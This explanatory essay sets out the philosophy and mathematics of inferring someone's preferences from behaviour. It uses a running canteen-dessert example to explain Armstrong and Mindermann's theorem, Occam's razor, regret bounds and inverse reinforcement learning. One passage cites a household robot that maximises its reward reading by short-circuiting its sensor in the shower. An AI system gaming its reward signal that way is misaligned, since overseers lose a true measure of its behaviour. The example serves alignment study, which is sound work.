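# Inferring Other People's Preferences: Whether a Human Judge Can Avoid Circularity

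## How one person works out what another wants, and where circularity could enter

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists attempt it with purchase records, social networking companies with click records, and everyone else by watching and listening. People misjudge, act on false beliefs and give in to impulses, so inferring a want from an action requires assumptions about how wants produce actions. A human judge's assumptions come from a human mind, which is also the thing being studied. The inference may therefore be circular, because the answer may describe the judge more than the other person.

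Suppose Ben is ordering lunch tomorrow for himself and his colleague Ana, and wants to get her the dessert she prefers. Ben is the judge, the one who infers, and Ana is the subject. The canteen offers cake or fruit, and over ten lunches Ben has seen Ana take cake eight times and fruit twice. He has also heard her say that she wants to eat fruit, and she seems to mean it. He could conclude that she prefers cake and that what she says about fruit is only talk, or that she prefers fruit but gives in to temptation when the cake is in front of her. Both conclusions fit everything he has observed.

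### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". In everyday speech, people also use the word for a mere ranking of choices. In that sense Ben has nothing to work out, because Ana mostly picks cake and therefore prefers it. His question only makes sense if what Ana picks can differ from what she rates higher.

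Behaviour is whatever an observer can record. It includes the ten desserts and, strictly, Ana's remark about fruit, since speaking is also something she does. Her remark is a first-party report, a statement by the subject about what she wants. It is evidence, but Ben still has to decide how her wants produce her remarks, just as he has to decide how they produce her dessert choices.

The more technical terms come from research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people actually want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, higher for what the person wants more. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes included. Feed the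 reward function to the planner and out comes the policy, π, the full rule for what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The policy covers far more than observed behaviour. Ana's includes what she would take if the cake were stale, or if she had to order on Monday for Friday. Armstrong and Mindermann use policies that fix one action per situation. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, instead let a policy assign a probability to each possible action. This suits Ana better, because she seems to take cake at the canteen counter with a probability of about 0.8.

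Ben's two verdicts fit the same equation. A common assumption is that choosers are approximately rational, meaning that they usually take the better option and slip more often when the options are close in value. According to Taylor-Davies and colleagues, people themselves seem to rely on this assumption when they watch others. In the standard formula, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. With two options, and the setting for random slips fixed at 1, the odds of cake over fruit equal e raised to the power R(cake) − R(fruit). Ana's odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so on the first verdict cake is worth about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) more to her than fruit. The second verdict assumes a different planner, in which temptation at the counter adds a bonus to whatever is sweet and within reach, without making Ana value it any more. If that bonus is 2.39, a number invented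 for this example, the same odds result when fruit is worth 1 more to her than cake. Her policy at the counter is identical, but her preference is reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this difficulty is general and that observation alone cannot remove it.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods work backwards through the equation, from observed behaviour to a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ben does informally what the inverse methods do with code and, like their programmers, he needs some idea of the planner before he can begin.

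Plenty of real judges reach the temptation verdict, even though it may look like special pleading for Ana. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed 50 people three maps of somebody walking to a meal. Two walks ended at a doughnut shop. The third ended at a vegetarian cafe, by a roundabout route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. 54% of people, with a margin of error of 7 points either way, said the walker preferred the cafe, though the walker had chosen it less often. This is close to an even split, so it doesn't prove that people favour temptation as an explanation, but it does show that about half of them were not simply counting choices. They could also use the detour as evidence, much as Ben can use Ana's remark.

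In another of their experiments, where participants knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, some gave a different kind of explanation, that the walker had not realised a nearer shop was open. Ben should likewise consider that Ana may have a false belief, such as that the canteen's fruit is always unripe. Evans and colleagues also mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

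### Simulating and theorising

At lunch, Ben uses theory of mind, the human capacity to attribute beliefs, wants and errors to oneself and others. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, trace the term to Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Philosophers often call the same capacity mindreading or folk psychology.

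Two camps have long disputed how people work out what others want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes the dispute at length. According to one camp's view, the "theory-theory", Ben relies on mostly unspoken rules about minds. One rule is that people who desire an outcome, and believe that some action will bring it about, will decide on that action, other things being equal. Ben uses this rule to infer that Ana wanted the cake, because she could see both desserts and reached for the cake. To conclude that she gave in to temptation, he needs a further rule, such as "people close to a treat often take it against their own better judgement".

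Simulation theorists think Ben can do without most of these rules because he can use his own mind instead. He imagines himself at the counter with Ana's beliefs and aims, sees what he would decide, and attributes that decision to her. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, the judge simulates a mental state, recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and then attributes it to the other person. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two accounts with two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. Using rules is like calculating from aerodynamic theory, while simulation is like building a model of the plane and testing it, with the judge's own mind as the model.

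Many researchers now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. In Jane Heal's version, we use simulation for rational steps, such as going from wanting sushi and knowing the restaurant's number to deciding to call. We use theory for whatever merely happens to a mind, such as the effects of a drug. Ana taking the cake is a hard case for this division. Ben can simulate her if she takes it for reasons, but he needs facts about cravings if a craving simply moves her hand. To know which method to use, he must already have partly decided whether her action is a choice or a lapse.

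Both accounts involve assumptions. The theorist's assumptions are the rules, while the simulator assumes that the other person's mind works like his own. Frank Jackson objected that simulation therefore rests on a theory too, the theory that human beings are psychologically alike. One reply is that simulation works if people are in fact alike, whether or not anyone believes it. That may save simulation theory as an account of how mindreading works, but it does not help Ben much, because he will find it harder to question an assumption that he has never held as a belief.

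Defenders of simulation theory also hold that people attribute their own mental states to others by default, and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. Adjusting means holding back, or "quarantining", one's own preferences during the simulation. This takes effort, and the theory predicts that judges will err by letting some of their own preferences affect the result.

Children learn early that such adjustments are needed. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, sat 14- and 18-month-olds in front of a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. Nearly all the children preferred the crackers. An experimenter tasted both foods, acting delighted with one and disgusted by the other, then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some. Of the 18-month-olds who gave her anything, 73% gave the food she had seemed to like. When she had seemed to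 like broccoli, 18 of 26 older children gave her broccoli, while seven of the eight younger ones gave her crackers, the food they liked themselves.

The figure of eight is small because 68% of the 14-month-olds gave her nothing. Eighteen months is also an early estimate. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked parents whether their child understood that other people might like broccoli, for example, even if the child did not. By the parents' account, half of children understand this only at 28 or 29 months. Parents may miss what a well-designed task brings out, so about 18 months is a fair estimate for the first signs of the ability.

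### Three worries under one name

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an argument as epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. William Alston, who introduced the term in this sense, argued that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without such circularity. If Alston is right, everyone who claims to know anything relies on some circularity, so its presence alone cannot disqualify Ben.

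The complaint that human judges can't avoid relying on human judgement is less precise than this. It combines three worries that need different answers. This division is the report's own, not a standard one.

Ben's own tastes may bias his verdict through egocentric projection, which means attributing one's own preferences to someone else. If Ben loves cake, he may find it hard to believe that anyone would rather have a pear, and conclude that Ana is like him. Projection can also bias him in the other direction. If he has spent months failing to keep to a diet, he may look at Ana's tray and see his own struggle. Neither case is strictly circular, but in both, Ben's verdict about Ana is partly about himself.

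To escape this worry, the verdict has to depend on the subject and stay the same when the judge changes. One test is to give the same ten lunches and the same remark to judges who love cake and judges who hate it. If their verdicts don't vary with their tastes, their own dessert preferences aren't influencing them. The test works only if the judges' tastes differ from the subject's, as the experiment with crackers and broccoli shows. When the experimenter liked crackers too, the younger and older children did about equally well, with 72% and 76% correct. A judge who shares the subject's preferences can project their own and be right every time. Psychologists have run many experiments to measure how much adults' own preferences influence their judgments of what others want.

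Suppose a hundred judges with widely varying tastes in desserts agree with Ben that Ana prefers fruit and lapses, and Ana says they are right. They could all agree because they share the same assumptions, even if the verdict is false. Ana understands herself with much the same ideas that the judges apply to her, such as that a plan made calmly counts for more than an impulse at the counter, or that regret afterwards is the sign of a mistake. These are normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. If they are wrong, Ana and the judges are all wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer from their theorem that humans "must share normative assumptions".

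This second worry, about shared assumptions, is the one that fits the strict definition, because people are using theory of mind to check theory of mind. It applies to research too. Evans and colleagues tested their algorithm by asking whether it drew the same conclusions as human judges, because people are good at this in simple, familiar situations. They also said that finding another standard was a priority for later work. Even in the broccoli experiment, adults used their own theory of mind to judge the children's. The experimenter acted out her reactions, adult coders confirmed that her face looked happy or disgusted, and a child was right if he or she gave her the food she had smiled at. There is little doubt that smiling at broccoli is a sign of liking it, but that is still an adult's reading of her face.

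To escape circularity here, the judge needs a check that could contradict the verdict even when the judge and Ana agree, and that bears on what Ana wants without relying on the assumption in doubt. Adding more judges who think alike does not provide such a check. Predicting Ana's next dessert at the counter doesn't either, because both planners worked out above give cake the same 80% chance. A judge who started from different ideas about wants and lapses and still concluded that Ana wants fruit would be more informative, provided the ideas differed deeply enough to matter.

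Both worries assume that there is a fact about what Ana prefers, which Ben might miss. The remaining worry is that there is no such fact, and that "preference" means whatever human judges attribute. Armstrong (2019) comes close to this view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that a claim about someone's preferences is an interpretation people choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Humans interpret one another instinctively and in much the same way, which is why, in Armstrong's view, they mistake their interpretations for facts. Philosophers have disputed similar claims about beliefs and desires for decades.

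Avoiding this worry requires a fact about Ana that makes one verdict correct regardless of what anyone would attribute to her. One test is whether every competent judge, and Ana herself after long reflection, could conclude that she prefers fruit and all be mistaken. Someone who thinks this is possible believes there is a fact for Ben to discover, and needs to explain what that fact is. Someone who thinks it makes no sense has to treat agreement as part of what makes the verdict true, rather than as weak evidence for a hidden fact, much as a word is rude because speakers of the language take it to be rude. Ben could still misjudge Ana on this view, as a foreigner can misjudge whether a word is rude, but his mistake would be to differ from how people in general would judge her, and it would make no sense to ask whether people in general were wrong about her.

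## What behaviour alone leaves open

Ben may be struggling only because he has watched just ten lunches. Suppose instead that he knew Ana's whole policy, meaning what she would take from any counter on any day and what she would say about it afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a judge who knows all of this about the subject. In 2018, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they showed that such a judge still cannot work out what the subject wants, and that preferring simple explanations to complicated ones does not fix the problem.

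### The theorem

The subject moves through a set of separate situations, or states, starting from a fixed one. In each state she chooses from a finite list of actions, and a known rule gives the probability of every possible next state. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Her policy π fixes one action per state, but that action can still depend on the past, because a state can include everything that has happened so far. The judge knows π and how the environment works, and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call any such pair compatible with the policy.

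Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. So nothing Ana does can rule out any reward function, including one on which she hates food and cares only about the colour of her tray. Ben can rule out a planner only if no reward function makes it return π.

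Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial, and it naturally feels like a cheat, because it uses a planner that ignores what its owner wants. Ben, like everyone else, believes that people don't plan this way, but he held that belief before he came to the canteen. He can't have got it from Ana's policy, because the absurd planner fits her policy perfectly.

### Absurd explanations that fit

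Suppose from here on that Ana always takes cake. The rest of the argument uses three compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate because each copies the policy into one half and leaves almost nothing in the other.

One account combines the indifferent planner from the proof with a reward of zero for everything. On this account, Ana wants nothing, and she takes cake simply because that is how she behaves.

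Another uses the greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. At the dessert counter, this leads to the ordinary conclusion that Ana likes cake. Oddly, it also implies that if she slips on a wet floor and drops her tray, she wanted to drop it, and that if she leaves her umbrella at home, she wanted to get wet. She never makes a mistake, because whatever she does counts as what she wanted.

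The same trick works when choices are probabilistic. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that one can always set an action's reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. For the Ana who took cake eight times in ten, this gives −0.22 for cake and −1.61 for fruit. The gap is 1.39, the same as Ben got earlier by assuming that she was approximately rational. The formula fits any behaviour, but Rawat and Rust warn that in general it does not recover the true reward.

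The last degenerate pair combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, with a reward function that assigns −1 to whatever the policy prescribes. On this reading, Ana picks cake because she detests it and always picks what she detests.

This reversal works on any compatible pair, including sensible ones. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then proceeds exactly as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Two reversals cancel:

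(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

One strange result comes from flipping Ben's temptation verdict, which gives cake a bonus of 2.39. In the flipped version, Ana values cake more than fruit but aims for whatever she values least, so she heads for the fruit until temptation diverts her to the cake.

| What Ana wants | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How the planner gets to cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are |
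| Whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| The opposite of whatever she does | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Fruit, but she gives in to temptation | −0.5 | 0.5 | Adds 2.39 to cake, then takes the highest total |
| Cake, by the sign flip of the temptation verdict | 0.5 | −0.5 | Reverses both rewards, adds 2.39 to cake, then takes the highest total |

Two opposite reward functions can both plausibly explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and decides to call. Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives, and both lead her to call. Her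 call doesn't reveal which she has, though someone who knew how she had estimated her chances could tell. Watching her play a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that a judge who interprets other people's behaviour in this way is already making many assumptions about them.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists routinely reject absurd explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and a physicist picks a simple one. Ben could try applying this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, to Ana's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a thing. A million nines have a much lower complexity than a million random digits, because a very short program can print the nines,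 but no program for the random digits does much better than listing them.

Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it may be, and call its complexity K(p, R). A program that prints this pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce Ana's policy. From the policy, a few more lines build the indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero. If these additions take up c bits of code, then

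K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The greedy and anti-greedy pairs satisfy the same inequality. Each adds a loop that compares the available actions and a reward function that runs the policy and checks whether an action matches. This extra code doesn't get longer as the subject gets more complicated. Ana's policy covers every situation she could be in and might take billions of bits to describe, while c might be a few hundred bits. All three degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

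Ben could rule out those three by hand, but the sign flip would remain. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are also nearly equal in complexity. The few bits those signs add are not a good reason to prefer one pair, because which pair needs them depends on the notation. If the notation takes how much Ana dislikes a thing as its basic quantity, the ordinary account of her needs the extra signs.

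Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the whole argument depends on the choice of notation, because complexity is relative to a programming language. A language could use the single character "0" for the sensible account of Ana and need pages for everything else. Between any two languages, complexities differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their proposition only for "reasonable" languages, those in which the few operations above are short. What makes a language reasonable is an old open problem. This is a gap in the formal result, but Ben cannot use it, because if he picked a language because it made the sensible account short, he would be putting his own view of Ana into the language.

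Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. The greedy pair is slow to run, since its reward function has to consult the policy once for every available action, so one might also penalise running time. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner survives this penalty, and that the greedy pairs survive if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Penalising only complicated rewards fails because no reward function is simpler than zero everywhere, and penalising only complicated planners fails because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Rohin Shah, who republished an earlier, informal version of the argument, finds the proof suggestive but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to every way of penalising complicated models in machine learning.

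This shows that absurd pairs are among the simplest, but not how simple the sensible pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is considerably more complex, but they call this a conjecture because nobody can prove it without first defining "sensible". They argue partly from the amount of detail that a sensible account of a person must contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers must include the size of this error for each product and each person. The greedy pair needs none of this detail because it assumes that nobody ever errs. They also argue that human judgments about rationality vary with culture and circumstance, so choosing one requires information that the policy doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists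 have also long looked for a simple recipe for rationality without finding one.

These arguments are weaker than the proof. A sensible account is complicated, but not necessarily more so than the alternatives, because Ana's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain contains something like wants and something like a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour might well include both. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate ones would be a few hundred bits longer. One could also describe the history of the universe as a bare list of events with no laws of nature, and few physicists worry about that.

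The best reply is that a sensible pair has to yield both what Ana does and where she goes wrong. A program that yields both will be longer than one that yields only her behaviour, unless there is a short way to calculate her mistakes from her behaviour. Nobody has shown whether there is one, so the conjecture is plausible but still open. Even if it is false, Ben is not much better off, because the sign flip does not depend on it and the shortest program for a human brain may not divide neatly into wants and a planner.

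### What it costs to act on a guess

Every compatible pair predicts cake, so none of this would matter much if Ben only wanted to predict Ana's lunch. But he has to order for her. His regret measures how bad a wrong guess is. It is the difference between the best result he could have achieved and the result he actually gets, both scored by her true reward function.

Suppose that either cake is worth 1 to Ana and fruit −1, or the reverse. If Ben orders only cake or only fruit for her, his regret is either 0 or 2. He can hedge by ordering half a portion of each, which is worth 0 to her in both cases, so his regret is 1. That is half the worst possible regret, and no order guarantees him less.

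The general proof uses the same pairing of a reward function with its negative. Under some R, let M be the best value anyone could achieve, m the worst, and V the value of what the judge actually does. The judge's regret is M − V. Under −R all values change sign, so the best achievable value is −m, the judge gets −V, and the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound:

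worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × the greatest regret that any policy could have

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with faulty reward signals. In one example, a household robot gets its maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. Without assumptions about which readings are faulty, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is right and the reward for baking cakes is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to people by treating their behaviour as a distorted signal of what they want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) separately proves a similar result. In its example, which is much like Ben's, either of two states might be the rewarding one, and no strategy does better than alternating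 between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

The bound limits what Ben can guarantee, but he may still do well. If he is 95% sure that Ana likes what she eats, ordering cake has an expected regret of only 0.1, which most people would accept. But his 95% is an opinion about planners, which he can't have got from her policy alone. If he treats it as something he has observed, he will order the whole cake without hedging and incur the full regret of 2 if he is wrong.

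### Why more experiments do not help

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2018 that the same behaviour can fit many reward functions. That ambiguity is milder than the one discussed here, and confusing the two makes Ben's problem look easier than it is.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide unidentifiability into two parts. One part, representational ambiguity, arises because adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what the subject should do, just as counting in cents instead of dollars wouldn't. They also include the reward function that is the same everywhere, which no experiment can rule out because it makes any behaviour optimal. They handle this case by defining success so that their method has to find the right answer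 only if the subject cares about something.

Experimental ambiguity arises when different preferences would lead to the same behaviour in the environment the judge observes. If the cake is always by the window, Ben can't tell whether Ana goes there for the cake or the view. He can move the cake and see where she goes. Amin and Singh prove that a judge who is free to choose the environments can remove all of this ambiguity with a small number of experiments.

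Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ana receives an arbitrary bonus for each situation she enters, discounted like any other future reward, and loses the same amount when she leaves it. The bonuses and deductions cancel along every route, so she behaves as before although her reward function has changed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour in a fixed environment therefore determines the reward only up to such a set of bonuses, however rich the data is. A second environment helps because actions lead to different places there, so the same bonuses and deductions no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ sufficiently in where actions lead.

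All of this assumes that the subject acts rationally in every environment. Suppose Ben hides the cake in a cupboard and Ana takes fruit. This may reveal her true preference now that nothing is tempting her, or she may prefer cake and not think to open the cupboard. More importantly, Armstrong and Mindermann's judge already knew what she would do, because the policy π covers every situation, including this one. Further experiments can only fill in parts of π, and their theorem starts from a complete π.

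The older methods work well when people are close to rational. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of its routes by 16–24%. People who drive to work every day are practised at choosing a road, and few of them want to sit in traffic. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the engineers supplied the assumption that drivers are nearly rational.

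Assuming rationality may not be enough either, because the judge also has to know what the subject believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The paper assumes that the AI's goal is known, and that the AI is competent and always picks what it considers best. Even so, the AI could hold either of two views of the world that fit everything an observer has recorded. For patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure, it would choose one treatment under the first view and the other under the second.

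### Hume's gap and the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to a much older argument. David Hume held that no set of statements about what is the case can establish what ought to be the case without some further assumption. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability. To say how likely Ana's behaviour would be if she wanted fruit, Ben has to average over all the planners she might have, weighted by how probable he thinks each one is:

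P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

Without the weights P(p), the left-hand side has no value, and her behaviour can't supply them.

The comparison is apt because calling one of Ana's choices a mistake requires a standard, which a record of her choices doesn't contain. But it is loose, since "Ana wants fruit" sounds like a description of Ana, not a claim about what anyone ought to do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a further step, from what people do to what an AI system should do, and calls the assumption that people act almost optimally "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". Ben has to infer what Ana wants from her lunches, and then decide whether he should order it. The theorem concerns only the inference.

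It also doesn't follow that Ana has no preferences. If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, we can't tell what they are, but we have no reason to doubt that there are two numbers. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* does go further, and opens with the claim that no agent has values unless one makes strong assumptions about its rationality. Its example is a simple agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it, or it wants to press the second and the switch frees it, or the switch changes what it wants. All three descriptions fit, even though we know the agent's entire program. For something this simple, there may be no right answer. Whether the same is true of Ana depends on what preferences are, which the theorem can't settle.

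The theorem does establish that a judge needs normative assumptions, but people disagree about how many. One reader told Armstrong that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of committing suicide. The reader argued that this example alone rules out the zero and reversed reward functions, and that a reasonable number of other examples would narrow the options to something safe. Armstrong answered that any particular wrong reward function is easy to exclude, but a great many of them are simpler than the right one, so anyone who keeps excluding them ends up writing out the right one by hand. Neither persuaded the other. The knife example is also evidence only for someone who already knows that people generally don't want to be stabbed.

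Later researchers have mostly accepted the need for assumptions and looked for better sources for them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for instance, cites the theorem and proposes learning how preferences lead to behaviour from cases where the rewards are already known, though somebody still has to say what the rewards were in those cases.

The theorem applies to human judges too, so neither observation nor a preference for simple explanations can explain why people agree in their judgements of one another. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

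Many of these assumptions need not be inborn, because teaching can pass them on and refine them, but a child needs at least one before the teaching can begin. Suppose a parent teaches a child that grabbing sweets is greedy, or that being sorry afterwards means one did something wrong. To learn this, the child has to take the parent's words and frowns as signs of what the parent thinks and wants, which already requires some assumption about how minds produce behaviour.

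## Choosing a model of how people decide

Ben has to assume something about how Ana's wants produce her actions, so he may as well write the assumption down. Economists and engineers usually start by choosing a form for the planner p, leaving a few numbers in it open. They then calculate which reward function R makes the observed choices most probable.

### The noisy-rational rule

The usual choice is the planner behind Ben's first verdict, in which Ana mostly takes the better option and sometimes slips. Its general form is the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit rule:

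P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)), summed over all options b

The number β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably a person takes the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer and closer to always taking the best. With only two options, the rule reduces to

ln [P(cake) / P(fruit)] = β × [R(cake) − R(fruit)]

For Ana the left-hand side is 1.39, so the earlier gap of 1.39 in favour of cake depended on setting β to 1. The gap is 0.69 if β is 2, and 2.77 if β is 0.5. Changing β makes the gap larger or smaller but never reverses it.

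The temptation bonus from Ben's second verdict can reverse it. With β at 1 and a bonus of t, the equation becomes

ln [P(cake) / P(fruit)] = R(cake) − R(fruit) + t

If t is 2, then R(cake) − R(fruit) is 1.39 − 2, or −0.61. Any t above 1.39 makes fruit the preferred dessert.

Even without a temptation term, the formula can be read in two ways. Ben has been treating the two fruit days as slips. Rawat and Rust describe how economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose the best option, but that an observer sees only some of the circumstances they are responding to. On that reading, Ana made no mistakes in ten lunches, and fruit was better for her on two of the days, perhaps because she had eaten a large breakfast. The gap is 1.39 either way, but a judge who thinks the fruit days were slips should order cake for her every day, while one who thinks they reflected hidden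 circumstances should first ask about breakfast.

The choice of β also matters more than the arithmetic above suggests. Compare two hypotheses, that Ana prefers cake by 1 and that she prefers fruit by 1. Each cake she takes favours the first by a factor of e raised to the power β. If β is 1, that factor is 2.7, which a few fruit days would outweigh. If β is 5, it is 148, so a single cake would be nearly conclusive. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove a more general result in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). If a person never errs, her true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the judge assumes, but once she errs, its likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise judges who are unsure of β to guess low.

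They also propose measuring β by giving people a known goal, asking for choices that serve it, and seeing how often the choices fall short. In their experiments, five responses to each of four practice goals gave a useful estimate, and using it improved the inferred rewards even when people's errors were systematic rather than random. The method works only if people pursue an assigned goal about as well as they pursue their own. Ben could hand Ana the wish list of an imaginary customer who loves fruit and count her mistakes. She would probably make hardly any, because a stranger's cake doesn't tempt her. He would then overestimate how reliably she serves her own wants, which is more harmful than underestimating it.

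### What more data do

By the standard calculation, eight cakes in ten lunches are compatible with a long-run cake rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A thousand lunches at the same rate would narrow this to between about 77% and 83%, which puts the left-hand side of the equation between roughly 1.2 and 1.6. But the extra lunches would not help determine how much of that number is due to wanting and how much to temptation.

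A different kind of observation looks more promising. Suppose the canteen also takes orders a week ahead, and Ana orders cake only 30% of the time. The logarithm of those odds is ln (0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The two situations differ by 1.39 + 0.85, which before rounding is 2.23, so Ben now knows that something worth 2.23 changes between ordering ahead and standing at the counter. If g is how much more Ana really values cake than fruit, t is whatever pushes her towards cake at the counter, and w is whatever pushes her towards fruit when she orders ahead, then

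g + t = 1.39

g − w = −0.85

The two equations have three unknowns. Subtracting one equation from the other gives t + w = 2.23 but leaves g free. Each row of the table fits both situations perfectly.

| What Ben assumes | Ana's real preference | Push towards cake at the counter | Push towards fruit when ordering ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering ahead shows what she wants | Fruit by 0.85 | 2.23 | 0 |
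| The counter shows what she wants | Cake by 1.39 | 0 | 2.23 |
| Temptation is worth exactly 2 | Fruit by 0.61 | 2 | 0.23 |
| The two pushes are equally strong | Cake by 0.27 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Both temptation and planning can distort Ana's choices. Most people would probably choose the first row, because temptation is a familiar weakness and planning seems calm. When she orders a week ahead, though, Ana may be ordering for the person she would like to be, or may have forgotten how good the cake is. She may even want different things on different days, in which case no single g exists. Her choices don't favour any of these accounts, so a modeller who picks a row is making a normative assumption, even though the decimal places can make it look like a measurement.

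Researchers have become good at choosing which new situations to observe. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) built a method that picks the next environment by how much it should reveal about the reward function. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that transferred to other environments. The main guarantee assumes that the person chooses as well as the Boltzmann rule allows and that the judge knows β. Without these assumptions, the guarantee gains an error term proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal. Ben can't use the method to find out how far Ana falls short, because he would have to supply that number as an input.

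### Models of particular biases

A temptation bonus is crude because it represents only that the counter changes something. Evans and colleagues built a planner that uses hyperbolic discounting to model why people abandon their plans. A reward at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k at 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about $3.44 to $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches and takes the $100. Ana would make the same kind of switch from a pear that does its good later to a cake that gives its pleasure at once.

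Their model distinguishes people who foresee the switch from people who don't. A "naive" walker sets out for the vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" walker with similar tastes expects this and takes the long way round. If the first walker is naive and not merely erratic, they must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, or they would not have headed for it, but not so much more that they would have walked past the shop. Ben could look for similar signs. If Ana enters the canteen by the far door to avoid the cake display, that is hard to explain unless she is partly planning against her own later choices.

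The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, starts with each equally probable within set limits, and calculates how well each explains the walks. From the three walks described earlier, two of which ended at a doughnut shop, it calculated a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. A version without impatience concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The temptation account became even more probable when the researchers made very noisy behaviour less likely from the start, so the answer depended partly on how much randomness they expected.

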